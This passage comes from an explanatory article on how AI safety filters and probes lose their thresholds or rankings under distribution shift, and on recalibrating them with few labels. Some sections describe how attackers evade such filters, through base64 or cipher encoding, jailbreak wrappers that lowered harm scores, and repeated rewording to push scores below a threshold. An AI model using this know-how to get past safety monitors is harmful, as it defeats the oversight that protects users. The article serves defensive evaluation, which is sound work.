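Such clues may include more than the encoding itself. Luo and colleagues used a simple measure of character variety, the entropy of the character distribution, which worked almost perfectly in the one-sided test for all three encodings. This is unsurprising for base64, but a Caesar cipher swaps each letter for another, which leaves the entropy unchanged, and the measure was close to chance before encoding. So the encoded prompts probably differed in some other way, perhaps by including an instruction to decode the text. That would also explain why some encoded prompts were five times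 as long as the originals, when base64 makes a text only about a third longer.

A test that encodes only harmful prompts may be more realistic, since attackers encode their prompts and ordinary users mostly don't. If so, encoding is a useful warning sign, and a filter can check for it directly, which works far better than using the harmfulness score. But programmers also paste base64 into chatbots for harmless reasons, and only a test that includes encoded harmless prompts can measure how often the filter would flag these prompts.

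We also can't tell from an AUROC of 0.5 why the ranking failed. Llama may have been unable to decode the text, in which case it probably couldn't have carried out the request either. A stronger model that can read the encoding would be at greater risk of complying, but its internal signals might also contain more information about harm.

### Upside-down rankings

When Luo and colleagues translated both the harmful and the harmless prompts into Japanese, AUROC fell to 0.228, far below chance. The harmless prompt scored higher than the harmful one in about 77% of pairs. The recalibration slope was −0.81, so prompts with higher scores were less likely to be harmful.

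An inverted ranking still carries information, unlike a lost one. Reversing the score turns an AUROC of 0.228 into 0.772, but an AUROC of 0.5 stays at 0.5. Neither moving the threshold nor applying a calibration map that keeps scores in order can reverse the score. When a score is badly inverted, the best threshold for F1 may flag nearly everything, as it does when a score is useless. An analyst who looks only at the oracle F1 could therefore mistake an inversion for a complete loss of ranking, but AUROC distinguishes the two.

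The researchers traced the inversion to the translation software, whose Japanese output was unusually uniform. The share of three-character sequences common to a pair of prompts averaged 0.151 for the Japanese translations, 0.062 for English text and 0.0065 for the Chinese translations. The researchers noted that 0.772 is close to the AUROCs on Chinese and French, and concluded that the translation reversed the order of the classes without destroying the signal.

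Uniform translations don't fully explain the result. If translation made all the prompts more alike, harmful and harmless ones should become harder to tell apart, which would move AUROC towards 0.5, not far below it. The simpler classifiers trained on the same attention weights had even lower AUROCs on Japanese, between 0.01 and 0.08. Reversing their rankings would give AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99, which is implausibly high for a harm signal that had passed through poor translation. Some feature of the translations may have tracked the label, for example if the software handled harmful and harmless prompts differently. The researchers are right not to treat the result as evidence of how well the score works on Japanese.

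In one test on images, the ranking was inverted for a known reason. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, studied safety probes in models that read images and text together. They collected 198 photographs, each paired with one harmless and one harmful request. When they split the data by request text, a photograph's harmful request could be in the training data and its harmless one in the test data. A probe that memorised photographs would then associate that photograph with harm and get the harmless request wrong. On one model, such probes had AUROCs between 0.11 and 0.29.

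Reversing those probes would give AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.89, even though the probes could not recognise harm in a new photograph. So an AUROC far below 0.5 shows that the score is related to the label in the test data, but not that the relationship would hold elsewhere. A developer who wants to reverse a score should check it on target data from a separate source.

### The same features with different classifiers

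Whether a ranking holds on new data can depend on the readout, the small classifier that turns internal signals into a score. Luo and colleagues compared three readouts. All three were equally good on the source data, but their average AUROCs on new domains ranged from 0.55 for logistic regression to 0.75 for the decision trees.

The inverted Japanese results lower all three averages. Without Japanese, the averages are about 0.86 for the trees, 0.76 for the support vector machine and 0.65 for logistic regression. The readouts still differ a lot, but logistic regression is no longer close to chance.

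All three readouts used the same 1,024 attention weights, so those weights must have contained information about harm that logistic regression didn't use on the new data. A failed ranking therefore doesn't mean that the language model has stopped representing harm. It may be possible to train a better readout on the same features, but its score would need its own threshold.

All three readouts did equally well on the source data, so performance there can't be used to choose the best one here. Decision trees had the best average, but only in one study with one set of features, so the comparison doesn't show that they are generally more robust.

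### From one image benchmark to another

Zhang and colleagues provide the strongest counterexample to the claim that thresholds fail before rankings. They used two public benchmarks, VSCBench and MSSBench, in which the safety of a request can depend on the accompanying image. For instance, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the image shows fresh food and harmful if it shows spoiled food. In both benchmarks, though, the label turned out to correlate with the image, so the researchers used probes that read only the models' internal representation of the image.

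One study trained linear probes at four depths in each of two models, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B. It set each probe's threshold for a 5% false positive rate on one of two benchmarks, then applied the probe and threshold to the other. Doing this in both directions for every model and depth gave 16 transfers.

The threshold failed badly from MSSBench to VSCBench, where the probes flagged 55% to 80% of harmless inputs. In the other direction, they flagged 2% to 14%. The researchers then set a new threshold from the scores of harmless target inputs, which brought the false positive rate to 4.2% to 5.1% in all 16 cases. That was almost guaranteed, because they measured the rate on the same inputs they had used to set the threshold.

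The next table shows why this repair did not make the filters useful. Its first four numeric columns are averages over the four depths.

| Model and transfer | AUROC | False positive rate, old threshold | Recall, old threshold | Recall, oracle threshold | Recall, trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MSSBench to VSCBench | 0.61 | 66.9% | 78.7% | 11.5% | 41.3% |
| Qwen, VSCBench to MSSBench | 0.57 | 3.5% | 11.3% | 14.8% | 29.9% |
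| SmolVLM2, MSSBench to VSCBench | 0.54 | 60.6% | 65.6% | 6.9% | 34.9% |
| SmolVLM2, VSCBench to MSSBench | 0.52 | 6.6% | 9.6% | 7.8% | 40.3% |

In the first row, the old threshold caught almost four-fifths of the harmful inputs, but it also flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones. After recalibration, average recall was between 6.4% and 14.4%. The oracle threshold, subject to the same 5% target, raised this only to between 6.9% and 14.8%. A random score would have caught about 5% of the harmful inputs.

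Individual transfers had AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.67, so the ranking had failed as well as the threshold. Even with a corrected threshold, the score barely separated harmful inputs from harmless ones.

The last column gives the recall of probes trained on the target benchmark itself and tested on new photographs. Zhang and colleagues also compare the transfers with a higher range, 34.4% to 88.9%, but in those tests the same photograph could appear in both the training and test data, as it did for 58.5% of the records on MSSBench. In the tests on new photographs, the actual false positive rates varied from 2.2% to 6.7%, so the comparison is approximate, but training on the target still gave two to five times the recall of the best transferred threshold.

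The researchers don't settle why the probes transferred poorly. One plausible explanation is that each probe learned what the harmful pictures in its own benchmark looked like. Moving between benchmarks also changes much more than paraphrasing does, because the pictures, the topics and perhaps the standard of harm differ. The result therefore doesn't contradict the smaller losses in ranking quality on paraphrases, Chinese and French. But it shows that a developer can't assume the ranking will hold just because the new task has the same name.

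### High confidence after the ranking has gone

Operators often can't run the oracle test because they have no recent labels. Some instead track the classifier's average confidence, which is the average probability it gives to the class it predicts. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested how much warning this would give.

They took 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and used a language model to turn each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. They trained a logistic regression classifier on 7,000 of these embeddings. To imitate an update to the language model, they added random noise to the test embeddings and left the classifier unchanged.

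AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, but mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, or 14%. The classifier made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8. Logistic regression is confident whenever an input lies far from its decision boundary. Random noise can move an input far onto the wrong side of that boundary, so the classifier remains confident in the wrong answer.

The 14% figure somewhat understates the warning. With two classes, confidence can't be lower than 0.5, so a fall from 0.85 to 0.73 is about a third of the largest possible fall. An operator tracking the average might notice it, but couldn't tell from the average whether the ranking had failed, the threshold had moved or users had started sending more ambiguous comments.

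The experiment is weaker evidence about real model updates than its headline claim suggests. The abstract gives the noise level as 0.02 and describes it as turning the embedding by about one degree, but the detailed results report the fall to 0.50 at a noise level of 0.028. By the paper's formula, the noise applies to each of 896 coordinates separately. At a level of 0.02, its total length is about √896 × 0.02 = 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding, so the embedding turns by about 31 degrees.

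Another of the paper's results is hard to reconcile with its method. In one version of the test, the researchers shifted every embedding by the same small amount in the same direction, and they report that AUROC again fell to around 0.5. With a linear classifier, this shift adds nearly the same number to every score, so it should misplace the threshold but leave the ranking almost intact.

Sahoo and colleagues caution that real updates may change embeddings in other ways. Their explanation of why confidence can stay high after the ranking has failed is sound. But the claim that a tiny update can destroy the ranking needs to be tested on real updates.

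### Attackers who change only harmful inputs

A change that moves all scores in the same way can leave the ranking intact, but an attacker has no reason to make one. In a real attack, the attacker lowers the scores of harmful prompts, while harmless prompts largely keep theirs. Each time a harmful prompt's score drops below a harmless prompt's, the classifier ranks that pair in the wrong order.

At first, the damage from an attack can look like a threshold problem. In the earlier bell-curve example, a threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of harmless prompts. If attackers who can query the filter rewrite each of their prompts until it scores 1.6, the filter catches none of them. AUROC is still 0.945, though, and a slightly lower threshold would catch every attack.

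If the operator lowers the threshold, the attackers can rewrite their prompts again. The table shows what happens as they keep rewriting, assuming all attacks have the same score.

| Score of every attack | AUROC | False positive rate needed to catch them |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.945 | 5.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.841 | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 30.9% |
| 0 | 0.500 | 50.0% |

Each new threshold catches the previous round of attacks but causes more false alarms, and each time the attackers respond, the ranking gets worse. The operator has to stop moving the threshold when the false alarms become intolerable. After that, only changing the score itself can help.

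An attacker has to lower a prompt's score without making the prompt ineffective. The jailbreak wrappers that Luo and colleagues tested lowered the scores of harmful requests and raised the share that Llama answered harmfully from 5% to 27%. Stronger attacks also got past the filter. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, it missed 325 of the 354 attacks that an automated judge rated successful.

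Those attack methods search only for prompts that the language model will answer. An attacker who also searched for prompts that the filter will score low could probably do better. They could also avoid any warning sign that the filter relies on. If the filter mainly recognises base64, for example, they can send the request in plain text or use a different disguise.

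## How can the threshold be moved, and how many labels does that take?

If a filter's ranking still holds on new data, a better threshold will improve its decisions. The most direct way to find one is to label some inputs from the target domain. Without labels, the operator has to assume something about how the target domain differs from the source. If that assumption is wrong, the new threshold can be worse than the old one.

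### Twenty labels or two hundred

In the bell-curve example where both classes' scores drop by 1, to means of −1 and 1, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 raises F1 from 0.657 back to 0.841. An operator who doesn't know how far the scores have moved can label a few target prompts and put the threshold halfway between the mean harmful score and the mean harmless score. This assumes the scores are about equally spread out in both classes.

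With n₁ harmful and n₀ harmless labels, and a standard deviation of σ in each class, the threshold has a standard error of

½ × σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

With ten labels per class, this is ½ × √0.2 = 0.22, and with 100 per class it is 0.07. The table shows the range that the threshold falls within in 95% of samples, and how that affects the filter.

| Labels | Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
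|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.44 to 0.44 | 0.925 to 0.713 | 28.7% to 7.5% | 0.797 to 0.844 |
| 200 | −0.14 to 0.14 | 0.873 to 0.805 | 19.5% to 12.7% | 0.833 to 0.844 |

Twenty labels usually recover at least three-quarters of the lost F1, because F1 changes little near its maximum. The false positive rate is much less certain, and with 20 labels could be anywhere from half to nearly twice the 15.9% that a threshold of 0 would give. An operator who needs a particular false positive rate therefore needs many more labels than one who only wants a good F1.

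The operator could instead try every threshold and keep the one with the best F1 on the labelled prompts. This method doesn't assume equal spread, but it is noisier because it depends mostly on the prompts that score near the best threshold. Only about 12% of prompts score within 0.25 of 0, which is two or three out of 20 and about 24 out of 200.

Both calculations assume equal numbers of harmful and harmless labels. If 1% of traffic is harmful, 200 randomly chosen prompts contain two harmful ones on average and have a 13% chance of containing none. The operator can find more harmful prompts by labelling more of the high-scoring ones, but must then reweight the sample to match the traffic before estimating precision or F1.

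### Guard models outside their usual task

Sadhu and colleagues give the clearest example of a large gain from a few labels. They tested their own score for regulatory breaches, four guard models (language models trained to detect unsafe content), and a general language model used as a judge without training for the task. They measured F1 at each system's own threshold and again at a threshold chosen with ten labelled pairs of compliant and violating cases.

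| System | AUROC | F1, own threshold | F1, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.908 | 0.158 | 0.804 |
| General judge | 0.901 | 0.831 | 0.817 |
| WildGuard | 0.875 | 0.124 | 0.715 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.749 | 0.265 | 0.580 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.656 |

Qwen3Guard ranked the cases well but flagged very few of them. Its F1 was 0.158, which means it caught roughly one violation in ten if the classes were about equally common.

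The guards were working outside the task they were trained for. Keeping personal data for too long may break the law, but it doesn't look like a request for a weapon. A threshold that suits dangerous content can easily be too high for such cases, even if the guard scores violations somewhat higher than compliant cases. The low F1 scores are therefore not evidence that these guards do badly at their usual work.

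Recalibration couldn't make up for a weaker ranking. When the two classes are the same size, flagging every case would give an F1 of 0.667, more than Llama Guard or the HarmBench classifier reached with their new thresholds. The general judge's F1 fell slightly, probably because its own threshold was already good, as with the harmfulness score on Chinese prompts.

### Aiming for 95% precision

A small number of labels helps less when the operator wants very high precision. In *Beyond Agreement* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight language models suggest names of genes, diseases and chemicals found in biomedical papers, and a classifier scores each candidate so that human curators can review the most reliable ones first. The researchers chose thresholds to give a precision of 0.95.

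On held-out papers from the same datasets, precision was 0.939. When they held out a whole dataset and chose the threshold on the others, precision averaged 0.910, and the share of correct candidates that the filter selected fell from 59% to 17%. They then chose the threshold using 25, 50 or 100 labelled papers from the held-out dataset. The table gives the results for 25 and 100, averaged over three samples.

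| Held-out dataset | Precision / recall, source threshold | With 25 target papers | With 100 target papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | 1.000 / 0.001 | 0.859 / 0.004 | 0.862 / 0.003 |
| NCBI Disease | 0.979 / 0.100 | 0.924 / 0.682 | 0.890 / 0.737 |
| BC2GM | 0.771 / 0.415 | 0.830 / 0.079 | 0.544 / 0.019 |
| JNLPBA | 0.889 / 0.165 | 0.875 / 0.296 | 0.903 / 0.066 |

None of the recalibrated averages reached 0.95. On NCBI Disease, recalibration was still worthwhile because the source threshold was so strict that it missed nine-tenths of the correct candidates. On BC5CDR, the perfect precision came from only five selected candidates, so neither threshold was very useful.

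Precision on BC2GM fell with more labels, though the average of 0.544 exaggerates the drop. The reported spread is consistent with three samples, two with a precision of about 0.82 and one in which the threshold selected nothing, which the researchers elsewhere record as a precision of 0. The dataset consists of genes, and the classifier had seen no genes in training. If few of its highest-scoring candidates are correct, a search for 95% precision pushes the threshold to the top of the scale, where it selects almost nothing.

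The two tests also differed in prevalence. About 55% of candidates were correct in the ordinary test but only 41% in BC2GM, and that difference alone would have lowered precision.

Resetting the threshold with labels from only one class can also give mixed results. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model and then reset a safety probe's threshold using only harmless prompts. On one model, this improved accuracy in eight of twelve cases and reduced it in the other four.

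### Sixteen labels for a new probability scale

An operator can use the target labels to refit the map from scores to probabilities, rather than to choose a threshold directly. Platt scaling fits two parameters, a slope and a constant. Temperature scaling fits a single parameter, T, and divides the log-odds of every score by it, so a T above 1 moves all probabilities towards 0.5.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared such maps on thirteen LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. Each judge gave a probability that an answer was correct, so correct answers here correspond to harmful prompts. The answers came from eight domains, including mathematics, code and summaries, with 40 answers in each. The study covers 1,176 transfers, each of which applies one judge's calibration map from one domain to another.

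In each transfer, the researchers fitted a map on 24 labelled answers from the source domain or 16 from the target domain and tested it on 24 other target answers. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which the map gave a worse Brier score than the judge's raw scores did. These results cover the 448 transfers in the main experiment, which used eight judges.

| Method | Target data used | Mean change in Brier score | Harm rate |
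|---|---|---|---|
| Source temperature | none | −0.147 | 0.13 |
| Temperature from the seven other domains | none | −0.163 | 0.17 |
| Source Platt map | none | −0.052 | 0.34 |
| Target temperature | 16 labels | −0.171 | 0.09 |
| Target Platt map | 16 labels | −0.136 | 0.12 |
| Platt map on reweighted source data | unlabelled questions | −0.052 | 0.34 |
| Source Platt map with prevalence correction | unlabelled scores | +0.023 | 0.49 |

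Afrin and Shihab compare the harm rate of 0.09 for target temperature scaling with 0.34 for the source Platt map, which differ in both the data used and the number of parameters. Using target labels instead of source labels lowers the harm rate only from 0.13 to 0.09 with temperature scaling, but from 0.34 to 0.12 with Platt scaling. Target labels therefore matter most for the Platt map, because it has a constant that partly reflects how common correct answers were in the source domain, and temperature scaling does not.

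The raw scores were also very easy to improve on. Their mean Brier score was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 from giving every answer a probability of 0.5. Target temperature scaling lowered the mean to 0.243, barely better than 0.25. Much of its benefit may come from making overconfident judges less confident.

The advantage of target labels was clearer on four newer, better judges, whose mean raw Brier score was 0.299. The source Platt map made the score worse in 55% of their transfers, while the target Platt map lowered it by 0.118 on average. The exact rates are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.00 to 0.24 for target temperature scaling and 0.18 to 0.48 for the source Platt map. The 448 transfers also contain only 64 separate target fits, because a map fitted on target labels is the same for every source domain it is compared with.

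A better Brier score doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. Temperature scaling changes only the slope of the map, which, as explained earlier, can't change any decision at a threshold of 0.5 but can at other thresholds. With T = 2, for example, a threshold of 0.1 on the new probabilities is equivalent to one of about 0.012 on the old scores.

Platt scaling can change decisions at a threshold of 0.5, sometimes for the worse. In a separate test, Afrin and Shihab fitted a Platt map on all domains except the target and accepted answers with a probability of at least 0.5. The share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and their measure of decision cost rose from 0.507 to 0.728. An operator should therefore use target labels to test the decisions as well as the probabilities.

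### Why a gap in accuracy is a weak warning

One possible warning sign that a map will fail is the accuracy gap, the difference in the share of correct answers between the source and target domains. For a safety filter, this corresponds to a difference in prevalence.

The gap matters only if the average probability doesn't change with it. Suppose that 70% of source answers are correct and only 40% of target answers. If the average probability also falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the map may still be well calibrated. If it stays at 0.7, the calibration error must be at least 0.3, because

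calibration error ≥ |share correct − average probability|

The accuracy gap is only a lower limit on the calibration error, which can be large even when the gap is zero. Afrin and Shihab give an example in which half of the answers score 0.25 and half score 0.75. In the source domain, each score equals the fraction of answers with that score that are correct, so half of all answers are correct. In one target domain, nothing changes. In another, answers that score 0.25 are correct 75% of the time, and answers that score 0.75 are correct 25% of the time. Half of all answers are still correct, so the accuracy gap is zero in both target domains, but the calibration error is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

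In practice, the gap poorly predicted the change in Brier score under the source Platt map. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 when another language model wrote the answers. It would have looked stronger, at 0.44, if the researchers had calculated the gap from the same labels they used to measure the outcome.

Measuring the gap also requires target labels. Afrin and Shihab turned the lower limit into a formal test that rejects a map when its calibration error must be above 0.10. With 1,024 labels from each domain, the test rejected only 13% of the maps whose error was actually above 0.10, and with 16 it rejected none of them. An operator with 16 labels would do better to refit the map, or at least to check the Brier score of the raw scores on those labels. That Brier score predicted the later error more reliably than the gap did.

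### Estimating prevalence without labels

Labels may be unnecessary if only the prevalence has changed. In 2002, Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker published a procedure that estimates the new prevalence from unlabelled scores and corrects the probabilities at the same time. It assumes that the scores within each class are distributed as before and that the probabilities were calibrated on the source data.

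The procedure starts by using the source prevalence as its first estimate and then repeats two steps:

1. Correct each original probability for the estimated prevalence. This multiplies its odds by the estimated odds of harm in the target domain divided by the odds of harm in the source domain.
2. Average the corrected probabilities over all target inputs. The average is the new estimate.

Suppose that half of the source prompts were harmful and that the filter gives every prompt a probability of harm of either 0.9 or 0.1. Among ten unlabelled target prompts, two score 0.9 and eight score 0.1. The average score, (2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.1)/10 = 0.26, is the first estimate of the share of target prompts that are harmful. This puts the odds of harm at 0.26/0.74 = 0.351, compared with 1 on the source data. A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9, and multiplying these by 0.351 gives 3.16, or a probability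 of 0.76.

| Round | Prevalence used | 0.9 becomes | 0.1 becomes | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.260 |
| 2 | 0.260 | 0.760 | 0.038 | 0.182 |
| 3 | 0.182 | 0.667 | 0.024 | 0.153 |
| 4 | 0.153 | 0.619 | 0.020 | 0.139 |
| Limit | 0.125 | 0.563 | 0.016 | 0.125 |

The limit is easy to check. On the source data, 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones scored 0.9. If 12.5% of target prompts are harmful, the expected share scoring 0.9 is 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.1 = 0.2, or two out of ten.

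To keep a cut-off of 0.5 on the corrected probabilities, the operator has to move the threshold on the original ones to 0.875, because the correction turns odds of 7 into odds of 1. The estimated prevalence has a standard error of about 16 percentage points with ten prompts and about 1.6 points with 1,000. Unlabelled prompts are usually easy to collect, so the main risk is that the assumptions are wrong.

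Suppose that five of the ten target prompts are harmful, as on the source data, but attackers have reworded three of them so that they score 0.1. The ten scores are the same as before, so the procedure again estimates a prevalence of 12.5%. It gives each of the eight low-scoring prompts a 0.016 probability of being harmful, when three of them, or 37.5%, are. The same mistake occurs in the bell-curve example where both classes move down. The procedure estimates fewer attacks because the scores are lower, so it raises the threshold when it should lower it.

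In the audit of LLM judges, the prevalence correction was the only method that worsened the average Brier score, and it worsened the score in 49% of transfers. Afrin and Shihab also built an artificial test in which only the share of correct answers changed. In that test, the correction lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, while using the true share lowered it to 0.173. They conclude that real changes of domain involve more than prevalence. This is probably right, although the test on real domains was hard for the correction because it had only 16 unlabelled scores per domain and started from a source Platt map that often transferred badly.

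### Reweighting the source data

Another approach to unlabelled data assumes covariate shift, so any given input must be as likely to be harmful as before. The operator gives more weight to source examples that are typical of the target, then chooses the threshold or refits the map on the weighted source data. The weight of an input x is

w(x) = probability of x in the target domain / probability of x in the source domain

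If medical questions make up 10% of the source prompts and 40% of the target prompts, each medical question in the source gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and every other source prompt gets a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. With exact weights, the average error on the weighted source data equals the average error on the target data, so a threshold that minimizes error on the weighted source data also minimizes it on the target data.

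Reweighting works only if the source data contain every kind of input that occurs in the target. If the target has medical questions and the source has none, there is nothing to reweight. Afrin and Shihab estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell source questions from target questions by their words. In the median transfer, the classifier separated them perfectly, so the two domains had no measurable overlap. After Afrin and Shihab capped extreme weights, the remaining weights were almost equal, and the reweighted Platt map had the same average Brier score as the ordinary one, 0.362.

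The method did work in an artificial test with overlapping data. Estimated weights lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as far as the true weights did. A lack of overlap is therefore enough to explain the failure on real domains, so we can't conclude from that failure that the relation between answers and labels had changed.

Translation creates the same problem for a safety filter, because an English source set contains no Chinese prompts to weight more heavily. The scores of the two sets may well overlap, but weighting by score assumes that a prompt scoring 0.45 is equally likely to be harmful in either language, which may not be true.

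### Why unlabelled data can't guarantee calibration

Better design alone would not remove all the weaknesses of these two procedures. Afrin and Shihab prove that no procedure can guarantee calibration on the target domain using only labelled source data and unlabelled target data, unless we assume some restriction on how the labels depend on the inputs.

In safety terms, the proof uses two target domains in which every prompt has the same text and the same score. In domain A, 25% of the prompts are harmful, compared with 75% in domain B. The unlabelled data are identical, so any procedure without target labels must return the same probability q in both domains. Its calibration error is |q − 0.25| in A and |q − 0.75| in B. These errors add up to at least 0.5, so at least one is 0.25 or more.

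The same argument applies to thresholds. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the operator should let the prompts through in A and block them in B. A procedure that uses only unlabelled data makes the same decision in both, so it is wrong in one.

Identical prompts can get different labels, as in the example, when people apply different rules, though they should usually get the same ones. Two companies might send the same questions about medicines to a chatbot, and one might prohibit what the other allows. Even under a single rule, many different texts can share a score, so an operator who works only with scores can't tell whether those texts have become more or less harmful.

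### Leaving a margin

An operator with no target data can choose a stricter threshold than the source data require, so that moderate changes don't push the error rate above its limit. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for medical documents that language models have summarised. The system shows clinicians source sentences that are probably important but missing from the summary. It has one threshold for a sentence's importance and another for how poorly the summary covers it. The researchers set both thresholds so that the system should overlook, on average, no more than 15% of the true omissions in a document.

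The researchers wanted 95% confidence that the system would miss no more than 15% of omissions, so their procedure set cautious thresholds. On the datasets used to set them, the system missed only 2% to 10% of omissions. The researchers then applied the thresholds from each of five datasets to the other four. The miss rate stayed within 15% in 19 of these 20 transfers and was 15.5% in the other.

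The statistical guarantee doesn't cover such transfers, so these are only favourable test results. Whether a margin is large enough depends on the shift. In the same study, the researchers also flagged unsupported sentences in summaries, with the same 15% limit but a smaller margin. On one set of hospital records, 12.7% of test documents had an unsupported sentence that the system failed to flag. When they chose the threshold on short documents and tested it on long ones, the figure rose to 17.5%.

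Cautious thresholds also give clinicians more to review. Even on the datasets they were chosen on, the thresholds for omissions showed clinicians between 26% and 72% of all source sentences. The researchers describe the transferred thresholds as inefficient. On radiology reports, for example, thresholds from other datasets missed about 0.5% of omissions, compared with 2.1% for thresholds chosen on those reports, so they probably showed clinicians more sentences than the limit required.

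The two thresholds also had to be set together. When the researchers calibrated the importance threshold and then added an uncalibrated coverage threshold, the system missed between 19% and 50% of omissions. A safety filter that flags a prompt only if it meets two separate criteria could fail the same way.

A guarantee of this kind requires a minimum number of labels, even if the system makes no mistakes on them. If the true error rate were 15%, the chance of seeing no errors in n documents would be 0.85ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 19, the minimum Bedi and colleagues report. By the same reasoning, an operator who wants 95% confidence that a false positive rate is below 5% needs at least 59 harmless inputs, or 299 for a limit of 1%. If the filter flags any of them, the operator needs more.

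### Monitoring the share of inputs flagged

An operator can also watch the share of inputs that the filter flags, which requires no labels. If a filter that normally flags 5% of prompts starts to flag 15%, the change will be visible within about 200 prompts, because the filter will flag about 30 of them instead of the expected 10.

In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) tested an AI system on three years of past mammograms from a British regional screening programme. After an ordinary software upgrade on the imaging equipment, the share of women whom the AI would have called back for further tests roughly tripled, so it needed a different threshold for each software version. With these thresholds, it would have called back 277 of the 303 women whose cancer the programme had found, and 47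 of the 138 whose cancer appeared between screenings. The researchers recommend checking thresholds in each new setting and monitoring the system for consistency.

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) found similar differences between devices in a Swiss programme (*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*). They applied a single threshold of 23, on a scale from 0 to 100, to 22,673 mammograms from three devices, then chose the best threshold for each device.

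| Device | Share with cancer | Flagged at 23 | Cancers caught at 23 | Own threshold | Flagged at own threshold | Cancers caught at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 0.6% | 23.5% | 67 of 74 | 37 | 12.9% | 65 of 74 |
| Philips | 0.6% | 5.0% | 23 of 35 | 16 | 8.4% | 27 of 35 |
| GE | 0.4% | 22.7% | 19 of 21 | 30 | 17.2% | 19 of 21 |

Cancer was about equally common on the Siemens and Philips devices, but the AI flagged nearly five times as many of the Siemens images. Prevalence can't explain that difference, so the scores must have been on different scales. Using a separate threshold for each device cut the overall share flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and caught two more cancers. The AI still missed 8 of the 35 cancers on the Philips device, where radiologists had missed two. Blum and colleagues suggest that some devices may be unsuitable for the AI altogether. The separate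 thresholds may also perform worse on new images, because the researchers chose and tested them on the same mammograms, and one device had only 21 cancers.

For a safety filter, the prevalence is usually unknown, which makes the share flagged harder to interpret. It equals

πR + (1 − π)F

where π is the prevalence, R the recall and F the false positive rate. One number can't determine all three. The table shows four situations in the bell-curve example, with a threshold of 1.645 and an initial prevalence of 10%.

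| Situation | Prevalence | Recall | False positive rate | Share flagged | Harmful share of flagged prompts | Harmful share of unflagged prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 0.639 | 5.0% | 10.9% | 59% | 4% |
| Twice as many attacks | 20% | 0.639 | 5.0% | 16.8% | 76% | 9% |
| All scores rise by 0.37 | 10% | 0.766 | 10.1% | 16.8% | 46% | 3% |
| Twice as many attacks, in disguise | 20% | 0.345 | 5.0% | 10.9% | 63% | 15% |

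In the second and third situations, the share flagged rises by the same amount. If attacks have doubled, the filter is working as before, and an operator who wants a 5% false positive rate should leave the threshold alone. If all scores have risen, the operator should raise the threshold by 0.37. An operator who always adjusts the threshold to keep the share flagged constant would let more attacks through when attacks became more common.

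The operator can tell these two cases apart by labelling some flagged prompts. Out of 50, they would expect about 38 to be harmful if attacks had doubled, and about 23 if the scores had risen.

In the last situation, the share flagged doesn't change, although the filter now misses almost two-thirds of a larger number of attacks. The flagged prompts also look much the same as at the start, so the operator can detect the problem only by labeling unflagged prompts. A random sample of 200 unflagged prompts would contain about 8 harmful ones at the start and 29 after the change. If only 1% of traffic had been harmful at the start, a sample of that size would contain about one missed attack, and the operator would need thousands of labels to detect a similar decline.
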